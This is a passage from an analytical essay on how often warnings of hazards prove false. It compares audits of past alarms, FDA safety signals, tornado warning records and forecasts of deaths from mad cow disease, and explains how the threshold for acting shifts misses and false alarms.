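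Green and Armstrong gave the power line forecast a −1 for accuracy, which on their scale means the effect was the opposite of the one forecast, so living near power lines would protect people from cancer. Gelman thought the score should have been 0, because he understood the consensus to be that power lines have no effect on cancer. He also thought "substantial" overstated the government's response, but he accepted that any measures against a nonexistent danger had been harmful.

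They also gave radon a −1, and here Gelman's objection was stronger. He called the belief that low doses of radon are good for the health a minority view. As far as he knew, scientists still believed that radon in homes causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. Green and Armstrong had also coded the government's policy as harmful. This was mainly advice from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that householders should test for radon and reduce it if it was above a set level. Gelman had himself criticized the advice as far from optimal, but he saw it as a trade of money for lives and guessed that most observers would say it saved lives at a reasonable cost.

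A reader who signed as Phil pointed out that the question asked about "substantive" intervention, not "substantial". He thought the radon policy met that wording because the government tested military housing and many states tested schools. He still changed the two codes that matter most, accuracy from −1 to +1 and the effect of policy from harmful to uncertain. He acknowledged that one could argue for a 0 on accuracy, but said that the best studies comparing lung cancer patients with other people found a higher risk at about the level where the EPA recommends action.

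These corrections barely affect the headline result. A power line forecast coded 0 is still a failed forecast, so even if Phil is right about radon, 25 of the 26 alarms remain wrong. The corrections cast more doubt on the coding in general. Gelman picked the two cases because he knew about them, not because they looked weak, and he found a wrong accuracy code in both. If only three of the 26 cases had such an error, the chance of finding one in both of two randomly picked cases would be less than 1%. Gelman did not pick his cases at random, and he relied on his own reading of the science. But Green and Armstrong later wrote that any effect of household radon is "small, or non-existent", which is a 0 on their scale.

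Gelman's more basic doubt was whether the cases were comparable with global warming. The number of people whom power lines or radon could kill has an obvious limit, whereas warnings about the climate include melting ice caps and flooded countries. He did not rule out learning about large risks from small ones, but the researcher would have to make that step an explicit part of the model, which Green and Armstrong had not done.

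### The same hazards in the audit of 88

Many of the 26 alarms also appear among the 88 cases that Hansen and Tickner sorted, which makes it possible to compare the verdicts.

| Hazard | Green and Armstrong | Hansen and Tickner |
|---|---|---|
| Radon in homes | effect small or absent | real risk |
| Mercury in fish | harm wrongly extrapolated from high doses | real risk |
| Acid rain | little damage, none to people | real risk |
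| Second-hand smoke and lung cancer | no serious harm to others | real risk |
| CFCs and the ozone layer | speculation | real risk |
| Mad cow disease | link to human disease unconfirmed | undecided |
| Fluoridated water | claims of harm unsupported | unregulated alarm |
| Vaccines and autism | no link | unregulated alarm |

The reviewers largely agree on the last two rows, because an alarm that didn't lead to regulation can still be false. They reached opposite verdicts on the first five, partly because they asked different questions. Hansen and Tickner asked whether there was a hazard and whether people or nature were exposed to it, while Green and Armstrong asked whether a particular forecast of catastrophe had come true.

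Radon shows how reviewers can reach opposite verdicts from similar facts. The gas caused lung cancer in uranium miners, and in the 1980s the EPA estimated that 8 million homes had high levels and that up to 30,000 people a year might die. If the true number is several thousand, as Gelman mentioned, the danger is real but the top of the official range was several times too high. By Hansen and Tickner's standard, this is a true warning. A strict reader could apply Green and Armstrong's standard and call it a failed forecast, although several thousand deaths a year is not a minor effect.

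The dispute over mercury is also about small doses. Nobody doubts that large doses can damage the brain, as they did at Minamata in Japan. In 2004 an EPA employee predicted that 630,000 babies a year would be born in the United States with potential brain damage because of mercury, and officials warned women about eating fish. Green and Armstrong reply that the EPA had set its safe level indefensibly low, and that most Japanese people exceed it through a diet that is good for them. PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011), an article about the project, argues that heavy fish eaters have shown only benefits, including greater intelligence at age four, so the warning led mothers to avoid a healthy food. This is a reasonable objection to advice that puts women off fish altogether, but it does not show that the mercury is harmless. The nutrients in fish could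 outweigh some damage from it, and a woman who chose fish with little mercury might get the benefit without the damage. Even if the hazard is real, the figure of 630,000 may have been too high, since a baby with potential brain damage may not actually have any.

Both pairs of reviewers cite the same American research programme on acid rain. Green and Armstrong report that it found little environmental damage and no harm to people, while Hansen and Tickner rely on the damage it found in mountain forests. These findings are compatible, and each pair based its verdict on the findings that mattered under its definition.

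The remaining disagreements are about the science itself. Green and Armstrong say that proper studies failed to support forecasts of serious harm from secondhand smoke. A chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume describes how the tobacco industry denied and distorted the evidence that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer. On the ozone layer, Green and Armstrong say the relationships are poorly understood and argue that the sea gives off 400 times as much chlorine as CFCs contained at their peak. Scientists now broadly agree that CFCs destroy ozone high in the atmosphere.

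If Hansen and Tickner are right about these five hazards, and the European Environment Agency is right about asbestos and leaded petrol, then seven of the 26 alarms were warnings of a real danger. The other 19, or 73%, might be false. That share is still high, but the list's compilers looked for alarms like one they already believed to be false, so there is no reason to expect the same share among warnings in general.

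### Lawless's list and Mazur's verdicts

Mazur worked from a list of American controversies over technology that Edward Lawless had published a generation earlier, in 1977. Lawless's team had found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which popular news reports about a technology had worried or alarmed part of the public. They chose 45 for detailed study, which they intended to be representative, but they did not closely follow any specific criteria. They left out routine problems such as transport accidents and industrial fires, dangers at work such as mine disasters, and matters of government security, except for the deaths of thousands of sheep near an army testing ground at Dugway, Utah.

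In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Mazur examined 31 health warnings from this collection, all first raised between 1948 and 1971. Their subjects included fluoridation, DDT, nuclear weapons tests, birth control pills and the artificial sweetener cyclamate. He checked each warning against about 30 more years of research and concluded that 18 had been valid and 13 had not.

Mazur knew that some readers would reject the exercise. Opponents of a technology tend to rate its risks higher than supporters do, experts disagree for ideological as well as scientific reasons, and some scholars would say that choosing between their claims is just politics. Scientists who argue fiercely about a new hazard often reach a consensus decades later, and Mazur used that consensus as his standard to reduce the problem. This standard is sensible for most hazards but imperfect, as recent studies of fluoride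 show.

His figures give a false alarm share of 13 in 31, or 42%. This is closer to the rate b/(a+b) in the table of four outcomes than any figure that can be calculated from the 88 alleged false alarms or from *Late lessons*, because Lawless collected warnings rather than mistakes or disasters. Mazur also counted false warnings whether or not a government had acted on them. One of the four false positives that Hansen and Tickner accepted under their stricter definition, the corn blight of 1971, appears in both Lawless's and Mazur's books.

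### What the true warnings had in common

Mazur mainly wanted to find out whether a newspaper reader could have told the true warnings from the false ones at the time. An abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes what appears to be the same plan, which was to judge more than 40 old case studies with hindsight and then search them for "hallmarks" of a valid warning. The features he examined included the source of the warning, the other alarms in the news at the time, and how much effort went into publicity.

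The source of a warning made the clearest difference. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognized institution proved true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizens' groups. Since the scientists' rate can't exceed 100%, the officials and citizens' groups must have been right less than half the time. Part of this difference may come from how Mazur judged whether a warning was true. He compared it with what scientists now believe, and the institutions that issued some of the warnings helped form that belief. But this can hardly explain the whole difference, because research at other institutions could have overturned an early finding, as it did with coffee and pancreatic cancer.

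Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared alone than if they arrived when the news was already full of other health threats. One possible reason is that an anxious public, and the journalists who write for it, will take up a weaker claim than they would in calmer times. J. W. Anderson makes a related point about DDT in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in *Resources*, the magazine of the institute whose press published the book. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) reached readers who remembered two recent alarms, a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide.

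By contrast, warnings that had been "hyped" were neither more nor less likely to be valid than others. Mazur called a warning hyped if its source or journalists had made unusual efforts to get more coverage. The finding weakens a common reason for dismissing an alarm, which is that its supporters are promoting it hard. People who know of a real danger have as much reason to seek attention as people who are mistaken. But with only 31 cases, Mazur could have missed a fairly large effect. If about half the warnings were hyped, a difference of up to 35 percentage points between the share of hyped warnings that were valid and the share of others could easily be due to chance.

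The evidence for the other two features also comes from a small number of cases. Mazur looked for distinguishing features in the same 31 cases he then used to show how well they worked, and anyone who tries several features on a small set is likely to find one that seems to fit. A fair test would apply them to new warnings. The features can also be awkward to use, as Carson's book shows. She had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen, not as a researcher at an institution, and her warning came amid other alarms. By both features, it should have been doubtful. But her book made claims about birds as well as human cancer, and a reader who dismissed one claim because of its source would have had to dismiss the other too. Anderson concludes that such odds, like a bookmaker's, are not a reliable guide to a particular case.

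### Why an old list is better evidence

Scientists had not yet settled most of the disputes in Lawless's collection when he published it, and Anderson notes that judgements on many of the cases have changed since 1977. Lawless therefore could not have chosen his cases to produce a particular share of false alarms. By contrast, the American Council on Science and Health could choose scares it already believed to be unfounded, and *Late lessons* could include cases selected because they were disasters.

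If 42% of Lawless's episodes, which numbered at least 200, were false alarms, there would have been at least 84 of them. Someone looking back decades later for alarms that had come to nothing could fill a list of 26 three times over, even though most warnings from the period were true. Green and Armstrong's result and Mazur's could thus both come from the same history, even if all their verdicts were correct.

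By 1977 Lawless already knew some of the outcomes, including that thalidomide had caused birth defects and that the alarm over cranberries had been false. A list drawn up before the outcomes are known can also be an unfair sample. His team followed no strict criteria, so they may have favoured long or bitter disputes, where warnings could be true more or less often than in the rest. Leaving out dangers at work probably lowered the share of true warnings, since several of the clearest cases in *Late lessons* came from workplaces, including asbestos, benzene and the pesticide DBCP.

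Even if the 31 cases had been a random sample, they would be too few for a precise estimate. A 95% confidence interval for the false alarm share runs from about 26% to 59%, so the figures can't establish that most warnings in the period were true. Changing the verdict on a single case would move the share by about three percentage points. Mazur also made all the judgements himself. Green and Armstrong coded their cases separately before comparing results, although two people who share an outlook may make the same mistakes. Mazur sorted every case into true or false, whereas Hansen and Tickner had an undecided category and put more than a third of their cases in it.

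The cases also come from one country in one period. The United States did not set up the EPA until 1970, and manufacturers in the 1950s could sell many products with much less testing than they would need today. The share of warnings that were true may therefore have been higher then than it is now.

Finally, a warning had to reach the popular news to get onto Lawless's list. A report like factory inspector Lucy Deane's on asbestos in 1898, which few people outside the government read, would not have qualified, however sound it was. A reviewer for *Choice*, a journal for librarians, quoted on the publisher's page for Mazur's book, remarked that there was no comparable study of warnings that nobody hyped or heeded but later proved true. Mazur's 42% is therefore an estimate for warnings that had already alarmed the public. Warnings that stayed in official files or scientific journals may have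 been right more or less often.

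## Systems that record every warning, and the effect of the threshold

Lawless's team could only find warnings that had reached the popular news. In a few fields, officials or researchers record every warning as they issue it, so the records include false alarms as well as warnings that prove right. Such records exist for the side effects of medicines, for new developments that might affect wildlife, and for tornadoes. They make it possible to calculate false alarms as a share of all warnings, but except with tornadoes, it is still hard to decide which warnings were true.

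### Drug safety signals

The FDA receives more than two million reports a year of illness in people who have taken a medicine, according to YubaNet (2022). A single report proves little, because people who take medicines also fall ill for other reasons, so the agency's staff look for patterns. If they find one worth investigating, they call it a potential safety signal. Mintzes and Fuller (2022), in *Radical transparency in post-market oversight of medicine safety*, note that a 2007 law requires the agency to publish its signals every quarter, whether or not they are later confirmed.

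In *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), Dhodapkar and colleagues at Yale used these lists to follow the signals to their outcomes. They counted 603 signals between 2008 and 2019, with a median of 48 a year. At the present volume of reports, that is roughly one signal for every 40,000 reports, so the agency filters heavily before it warns anyone. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of the signals, or 68.5%. It had resolved 93% of the signals that were at least three years old, so most of the open ones were recent.

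The agency acted on 322 of the 413 resolved signals (78%) and closed the other 91 without action. Its actions included a change to the drug's label in 319 cases and a public announcement in 59.

The 78% is the share of signals that led to action, which may differ from the share that were true. Action shows that officials thought a suspicion was strong enough to mention to doctors and patients, and adding a line to a label is a minor precaution. The same evidence might have been far too weak to justify taking the drug off the market. A decision not to act also doesn't prove that a drug is safe.

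Dhodapkar and colleagues therefore looked for independent support in research published before or after each of the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. They found 1,712 relevant publications, but 70% were case reports or case series, which describe patients without comparing them with anyone else. The FDA had resolved 76 of the 82 signals, and relevant publications existed for 57 of those. In 17 of the 57 (30%), at least one study supported the agency's action. The FDA's Sentinel Initiative, which checks suspected side effects in large sets of health data, had published assessments relevant to four of the resolved signals, and none of these assessments supported the action taken.

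The other 70% were not necessarily false alarms. Schneider (2022), in *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions*, explains that an action counted as corroborated only if a study found a statistically significant link between the drug and the harm, so case reports did not qualify. Researchers may never have properly tested many of the signals, and some side effects are too rare for any feasible study to detect. FDA staff can also see evidence that outsiders can't, including the full text of the reports, unpublished trial data and the decisions of foreign regulators. Dhodapkar and colleagues could not tell whether the agency had good undisclosed evidence or had acted on too little.

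Of the resolved signals, 22% were false alarms if every action marks a real harm, and 70% were if only the corroborated actions do. The true share could lie outside this range, since the agency may have closed some cases in which the drug was harmful. Regulators who monitor the same medicines also disagree about when a warning is justified. Mintzes and Fuller point out that the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia print different warnings in their drug information.

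### A list of 15 topics from 2009

Conservation scientists have a much shorter record. In 2009 a group of them held the first global "horizon scan", a search for little-known developments that might have large effects on biodiversity, and chose 15 topics. A decade later, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, traced each topic through scientific journals and the news. Five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become widely important. Six had moderate effects, one had a small effect, and three had not emerged.

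On these figures, 20% of the topics came to nothing. With only 15 topics, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 45%.

The result is limited evidence about warnings of harm. The five successes include potential benefits, such as synthetic meat, which could relieve pressure on wildlife by reducing the land needed for cattle, and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment. The reviewers measured attention as well as effects, and a topic can get wide coverage in journals and newspapers without doing much damage. The same research group had run the original scan, so the reviewers were partly assessing their own work. A topic that has not emerged in ten years may still do so, as the long delays with asbestos show. Even so, the group fixed its list before anyone knew the outcomes, which *Late lessons* and *Facts Versus Fears* did not do.

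### Tornado warnings

The outcome of a tornado warning is usually clear within the hour. The US National Weather Service issues about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, a dataset from its parent agency, NOAA. Each warning covers a marked area for a limited time and counts as correct if a tornado occurs there during that time.

The service's official goals are to detect at least 72% of tornadoes and to keep false alarms to no more than 71% of warnings. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, checked its performance for the inspector general of the Commerce Department. The service met the false alarm goal in nine of the 12 fiscal years from 2011 to 2022 but consistently fell short of the detection goal. According to NOAA's data, it detected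 57%, 58% and 61% of tornadoes in three years when the goal was 72%.

These figures give a rough picture of one year. If 71% of 2,900 warnings are false, there are about 2,060 false alarms and 840 correct warnings. The country had about 1,400 tornadoes a year between 2008 and 2022, so at 58% detection forecasters warn of about 810 and miss about 590. The counts of correct warnings and detected tornadoes come from separate records and nearly agree, which suggests that the estimate is reasonable. Officials thus accept more than two false alarms for every correct warning and still miss about 40% of tornadoes.

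Even this record depends on definitions. The detection figure is averaged over each minute of a tornado's track, so a tornado that forecasters warned about halfway through counts as half detected. The service averages lead time in the same way. In December 2022 a tornado in the Dallas–Fort Worth area stayed on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came seven minutes after it touched down. The first people in its path had no notice, yet the official method gives the tornado a lead time of 2.65 minutes. Bewley and colleagues found that the public website still described an older method, which would have given a lead time of zero.

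The number of false alarms is uncertain too, because the service learns of most tornadoes from spotters and damage surveys. If a tornado crosses empty land and nobody notices, a correct warning can be recorded as a false alarm. The averages also give most weight to weak tornadoes. Only about 44 a year are rated EF3 or higher on the scale of tornado strength, which runs from EF0 to EF5. For these stronger tornadoes, the service has met its goal of 13 minutes' lead time since 2008, though it has missed that goal for tornadoes as a whole.

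Complaints about missed tornadoes have continued. *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings* (Gerard, 2026) described storms that October in which radar clearly showed a tornado's debris near San Mateo, New Mexico, but forecasters had issued no warning. Gerard, a retired government meteorologist, thinks the trouble began when managers came to regard tornado warnings as a solved problem and let training decline, long before the staff cuts of 2025. He wants specialists to issue the warnings, instead of generalists at 122 local offices. If he is right, forecasters could catch more tornadoes without issuing more false alarms. They could also catch more by warning more readily, but that would increase false alarms.

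### Better warnings and more warnings

Signal detection theory separates a change in how well forecasters can identify dangerous storms from a change in how readily they issue warnings. Suppose forecasters score every storm by how threatening it looks and issue a warning when the score reaches a threshold. Storms that go on to produce tornadoes tend to score higher than the rest, but the two groups overlap. Better radar or training moves the groups further apart, so forecasters can reduce missed tornadoes and false alarms at the same time. If they only lower the threshold, they miss fewer tornadoes but issue more false alarms, and raising it has the opposite effect.

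*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) uses this theory to examine American warnings from 1986 to 2016. Until about 2006, forecasters warned of a growing share of tornadoes in advance, while the share of warnings that were false alarms slowly fell. Since misses and false alarms both became less frequent, the warnings themselves must have been getting better. Gerard remembers these as the years when the service brought in Doppler radar and trained its staff intensively to use it.

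The pattern changed in 2012, when false alarms fell but so did detection and lead time. Brooks and Correia saw signs of a new emphasis on avoiding false alarms. Bewley and colleagues connect the change with the tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one that devastated Joplin, Missouri, after which forecasters seem to have demanded stronger evidence before issuing a warning. The evidence that forecasters raised their threshold is good but not conclusive. The service also shortened the standard duration of its warnings in 2012, which could by itself leave more of a tornado's track uncovered. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause of the decline.

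Preferences had been different a few years earlier. When the service missed its false alarm target in 2005, officials explained that with existing technology, better detection meant more false alarms. They added that emergency managers and journalists had said in surveys that they could tolerate the extra false alarms in return for earlier and more accurate warnings.

The 1,000 suspected hazards from the background section, 100 of them real, show how much a threshold can matter. A strict regulator who waits for strong evidence might catch 30 of the real hazards and wrongly flag 1% of the 900 harmless suspects. A lenient regulator might catch 90 and wrongly flag 20% of the harmless ones. The middle row of the table repeats the original example.

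| Threshold | Real hazards caught | False alarms | False alarm share | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 9 | 9/39 = 23% | 70 |
| Middle | 80 | 90 | 90/170 = 53% | 20 |
| Lenient | 90 | 180 | 180/270 = 67% | 10 |

The same people using the same tests could produce all three rows by changing only how much evidence they require. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one catches 50 more hazards but adds 81 false alarms. Moving from the middle threshold to the lenient one adds 90 false alarms and catches only ten more hazards, because the easy ones have already been caught and the rest look much like harmless things.

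### How probable a hazard must be

Whether ten more hazards are worth 90 more false alarms depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a suspected hazard is real, C the cost of a needless measure and L the loss from a missed hazard. A regulator who acts makes a mistake only if the hazard is absent, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)C. A regulator who waits makes a mistake only if the hazard is real, so the expected cost of waiting is pL. It is better to act when

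pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(L + C) > C, and therefore

p > C/(C + L)

If a missed hazard and a needless measure do equal harm, the regulator should act when the hazard is more likely real than not. If a miss does 20 times as much harm, the threshold falls to a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. The regulator would then be right to act on suspicions that prove false 19 times out of 20.

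Applying the same costs to the table gives the figures below. Each is the number of false alarms times C, plus the number of misses times L.

| Loss from one miss | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = C | 79C | 110C | 190C |
| L = 5C | 359C | 190C | 230C |
| L = 20C | 1,409C | 490C | 380C |

Each threshold has the lowest total loss in one row of the table. The lenient threshold does better than the middle one when a miss is more than nine times as bad as a needless measure. This agrees with the formula, which sets the bar for acting at 10% when L is 9C, because 10% of the extra suspects that the lenient threshold flags are real hazards. When L is 20C, the lenient threshold is the best of the three, even though two thirds of the measures it leads to are needless.

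This helps explain why the FDA changes so many labels. A label change is a small burden compared with an injury it might prevent, so even a modest probability of harm can justify one. Banning a useful medicine is a much larger burden and needs correspondingly stronger evidence. The amount of evidence an agency needs before acting therefore depends on the measure it is considering.

The formula works for measures that cost money even when the hazard is real, provided that L is the damage the measure would have prevented minus its price. The 6% figure for the swine flu programme comes from the same calculation. The rule assumes a single choice between acting and waiting, but a regulator can often take a cheap step first, such as paying for another study, and decide about a ban afterwards.

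It also requires someone to estimate p, which is already hard when the threshold is 5%. If a disaster would be a million times as costly as the precaution, the threshold falls to about one in a million, and hardly any evidence can distinguish a probability slightly above that from one slightly below it. People can then agree on the costs and still have no way to tell whether a particular feared disaster is likely enough to justify the precaution.

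### Screening for rare hazards

When a hazard is rare, even an excellent test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an airport scanner detects 99.5% of weapons and correctly clears 98% of unarmed passengers, and one passenger in 10,000 carries a weapon. Among 10,000 passengers, the scanner will almost certainly detect the armed one, but it will also flag about 200 who are unarmed, so only about 0.5% of its alarms will be correct. For most alarms to be correct, the scanner would have to flag fewer than one unarmed passenger in 10,000.

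The usual remedy is a second test for everyone who fails the first. About one in 200 of those people is armed, compared with one in 10,000 of all passengers. If the second test is equally accurate and makes its errors independently, about 20% of those who fail both are armed. After a third such test, the figure is about 92%. The FDA does something similar when it reduces two million reports to a few dozen signals and then investigates each one. For many environmental hazards, however, good independent tests soon run out, and studies that share the same weakness don't count as independent tests.

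A long run of false alarms can also change how people respond. In May 2000, bacteria in the drinking water of Walkerton, Ontario, killed seven people and made more than 2,000 ill. For years, routine tests had been finding bacteria that indicate poor disinfection, and nobody had made the necessary improvements. Most such results are not followed by an outbreak, so the operators may have learned from experience to ignore them. That was probably only part of the cause. Dennis O'Connor, the judge who led the public inquiry, also held the regulators responsible.

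Sydney had the opposite experience in 1998. Tests appeared to show huge numbers of a parasite in the city's treated water, which served three million people, and the authorities told residents to boil it. Doctors saw no increase in illness, and specialists were still arguing years later about whether the parasite had been there. The episode cost several million dollars, but the greater harm may come later if residents ignore the next notice. A full estimate of C should include this loss of trust, which raises the threshold for acting. At Walkerton, though, the better response to the positive tests would have been to repair the disinfection system, which would have been useful whether or not an outbreak was near.

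Adjusting the threshold does not help if a test looks for the wrong thing. A metal detector will miss plastic explosives however sensitive its setting. Something similar happened with breast implants, when doctors were looking for connective tissue disease and the confirmed danger turned out to be a lymphoma. Figures for false alarms and misses cover only the harm a test looks for, so they can look good until an unexpected harm appears.

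### Boffetta and Blair on false findings

Epidemiologists set a threshold too, each time they decide whether a statistical link is strong enough to report. In 2008 Boffetta and five colleagues appealed for "epistemological modesty" in cancer research, by which they meant more scepticism towards new positive results. They listed seven reasons why a reported link may be false:

- researchers test many links at once, and a few will look significant by chance
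- they search for effects in subgroups after seeing the data
- they measure exposure or illness inaccurately
- they choose participants who are not comparable
- they overlook another factor, such as smoking, that explains the link
- small early studies exaggerate effects
- studies that find nothing are less likely to reach a journal.

Boffetta and colleagues cited a simulation in which overlooked factors alone made a harmless exposure appear to raise risk by 50% to 100%. They also accused epidemiologists of "hyping" new findings, and argued that the resulting errors could lead governments to adopt costly and even harmful measures. As a partial remedy, they wanted researchers to say in advance which results they would report.

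Blair and colleagues accepted that false positives occur but thought this picture one-sided. Besides the classification errors described earlier, they pointed to studies that measure exposure too crudely. In a study of British doctors, smokers as a whole had 12 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, but the risk was about six times as high for those who smoked one to four cigarettes a day and 51 times as high for those who smoked 35 to 40. At one steel mill, coke plant workers had 1.7 times the expected number of lung cancer deaths. Nearly all the excess came from a small group who worked on top of the ovens, and those who had done so for at least five years had ten times the expected number. If the danger had been somewhat smaller, a study of the whole plant could easily have missed it.

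They also replied to some of the seven points directly. They wrote that smoking seldom explains links between occupations and lung cancer, even though it is a powerful cause of the disease and some occupations include more smokers than others. They distinguished testing thousands of genes with no particular expectation from testing one chemical that researchers have good reason to suspect.

To test the charge of hype, Blair and colleagues checked the wording of the papers that Boffetta's group had criticized, such as one linking abortion with breast cancer. None of the papers claimed to have proved a cause, and none called for public action. Papers by members of Boffetta's group used similar language. One of them reported a link between the chemical acrylonitrile and lung cancer, although the group used other researchers' report of the same link as an example of a hyped false positive. The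 comparison weakens the charge that the criticized researchers were unusually reckless, but not the claim that the field reports too many links that prove false.

Much of the disagreement would be explained if the two groups are measuring different things. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible links by the usual standards, accepting 5% of false links and detecting 80% of real ones. If a third of the links are real, about 11% of the positive findings and 10% of the negative findings will be wrong. If only a tenth are real, 36% of the positive findings will be wrong, as in the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, but only 2% of the negative findings will be. Boffetta's warning therefore applies best to speculative research, where few of the suspected links are real, and Blair's to research on substances already under strong suspicion.

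Blair's main argument is that poor measurement of exposure hides real dangers. It also supports Boffetta's argument in one respect, because poor measurement makes the positive findings less trustworthy. Suppose it cuts the detection rate from 80% to 40%, again with a tenth of the links real. The studies then miss 60 real links instead of 20. They still produce 45 false positives, but only 40 true ones instead of 80, so the share of positive findings that are false rises from 36% to 53%.

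Neither group could say how common the errors were. Blair and colleagues objected that their opponents had argued from a handful of examples, which they compared to judging a coin biased after one run of tosses. A fair count would need every result, including the false negatives.

They also argued that a new positive finding attracts other researchers, who soon refute it if it is wrong, as happened with the reported link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. Researchers may not follow up a false negative. If so, scientists will discover their false positives faster than the hazards they missed, and a list of known errors will make the field look more prone to false alarms than it is.

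### What cautious regulators do to the record

The people who warn and the officials who act usually have different thresholds. Suppose scientists and campaigners apply the middle threshold to the 1,000 suspects, while regulators apply the strict one and act only on suspects that somebody has warned about. Scientists and campaigners issue 170 warnings, of which 90 are false. Regulators act on 39 warnings, nine of them false. The other 81 false warnings never lead to a measure, so an audit of needless regulation would not count them. Regulators also fail to act on 50 of the 80 true warnings, and nobody warns about another 20 hazards, so 70 hazards are missed.

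An auditor would find nine needless measures and 70 missed hazards, and could fairly say that regulatory false positives were comparatively rare, even though more than half the warnings were false. If regulators instead acted on every warning, there would be 90 needless measures and 20 missed hazards, with the same hazards and the same quality of evidence.

Hansen and Tickner's four confirmed false positives may therefore reflect regulators' reluctance to act rather than reliable warnings. Their own explanation suggests this too, since they say that courts and slow procedures block all but the best-supported measures. A regulator who waits until a hazard is 95% certain will rarely act needlessly, whatever the quality of the warnings. By the cost rule, such a regulator behaves as if a needless measure were 19 times as bad as a missed hazard. Few people would defend that weighting for asbestos,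 though some might for a ban on a valuable medicine.

Reliable warnings would also produce few false positives, so the small number doesn't show that warnings are poor either. Evidence from regulators with a low threshold for acting would be more informative, because unreliable warnings would lead them to take many needless measures. The FDA's label changes are the closest example here, but researchers would have to test far more of the suspected side effects to know how many of the 319 changes were needless.

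## Real hazards whose size was misjudged, and harms that were averted

Most reviewers asked whether a feared harm existed, and few compared its size with the forecasts. A warning can be exaggerated even when the danger is real, as with mad cow disease. British officials first told people that they were probably safe. After the disease had begun to kill people, scientists published forecasts of deaths that reached six figures.

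### Mad cow disease: reassurance, then proof

Farmers spread bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) by feeding cattle the remains of other cattle. Officials had reason to think people would not catch it, because people had eaten sheep with a similar disease, scrapie, for centuries without apparent harm (Smith, *The epidemics of bovine spongiform encephalopathy and variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease*, 2003). The government still took some precautions, banning such feed in 1988, taking cattle brain and spinal cord out of human food, and setting up a unit in 1990 to look for human cases.

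In public it was more confident. In May 1990 scientists at Bristol University found that cats could catch a disease of this type, so it could apparently cross between species. Robert Lacey, a microbiologist who had once advised the government, said that nobody should eat beef until farmers had destroyed half the country's herds. The Independent reports that two days later the agriculture ministry, under John Gummer, put out a press release headed "British Beef is Safe: Gummer". According to Prospect, the lasting image of the affair is of Gummer feeding his daughter a burger.

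In 1995 doctors found Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease that usually strikes people over 60, in two British teenagers. More young patients followed, and their brains showed a new pattern of damage. In March 1996 the government announced that this new variant, vCJD, probably came from BSE. The evidence was still thin. Both diseases seemed confined to Britain and the timing was plausible, but the patients' diets had not differed noticeably from other people's. About a year later, laboratory work showed that the agents causing the two diseases were indistinguishable, which Smith regards as proof beyond reasonable doubt. The link had been well established for more than a decade when Green and Armstrong called it unconfirmed.

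By 1996 most of the exposure had already happened. *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, 2002) estimated that about 750,000 infected cattle had entered the British food supply since 1980. Most cattle went to slaughter at two to two and a half years old, long before they would have shown symptoms.

### How many people would die

The first published forecast appeared in January 1997, when there were 14 confirmed cases. *Scientists predict CJD deaths for 30 years* (Arthur, 1997) reported that the toll would probably be between 1,000 and 10,000. Simon Cousens, one of the forecasters, was more guarded at the press conference. Leff quotes him as saying that the small number of cases had helped to rule out "the more catastrophic scenarios", but that a large epidemic was still possible.

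Ghani's group then produced a series of forecasts. Their model combined the number of infected cattle that people had eaten with two unknowns: how many people one infected animal would infect, and how long the disease took to appear. A few dozen early deaths could be a large part of a small epidemic if the incubation period was short, or the first few of a huge one if it was long. The group ran the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions and kept those that matched the deaths so far.

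| Cases used, to the end of | UK deaths by then | Upper limit of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 23 | over 1 million in total |
| 1999 | 56 | about 140,000 in total |
| 2000 | 84 | about 50,000 more |
| 2001 | 104 | about 7,000 more |
| 2002 | 121 | 540 more |

The upper limit on projected vCJD deaths fell more than a thousandfold in five years, mainly because deaths peaked at 28 in 2000 and then declined. New victims also continued to be young, which suggested that older people were at less risk. By 2003 the best estimate in *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues) was only 40 more deaths.

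The final toll has been close to that. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) counts 232 cases worldwide, including 178 in Britain, which is 57 more than the deaths recorded there by the end of 2002. *Variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease surveillance in Spain, 1993–2021* (De Pedro-Cuesta, García López and colleagues, 2026) reports 233 deaths worldwide by July 2024. The last known British patient died in 2016. Roberts and colleagues expect an average of 2.7 further cases in Britain, though they think the most likely number is zero.

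### Was the forecast inflated?

The best-known forecast in the series, from 2000, gave a range of 63 to 136,000 deaths. The range contained the right answer, but its top was more than 750 times the toll so far, so the forecast gave people very little information. Roy Anderson, one of the forecasters, later told Prospect that "in a normal world" they would not have published it, because they didn't know how infectious the meat was or how long the disease took to develop. A newspaper that printed only the larger number gave its readers an inflated warning that the scientists had not made.

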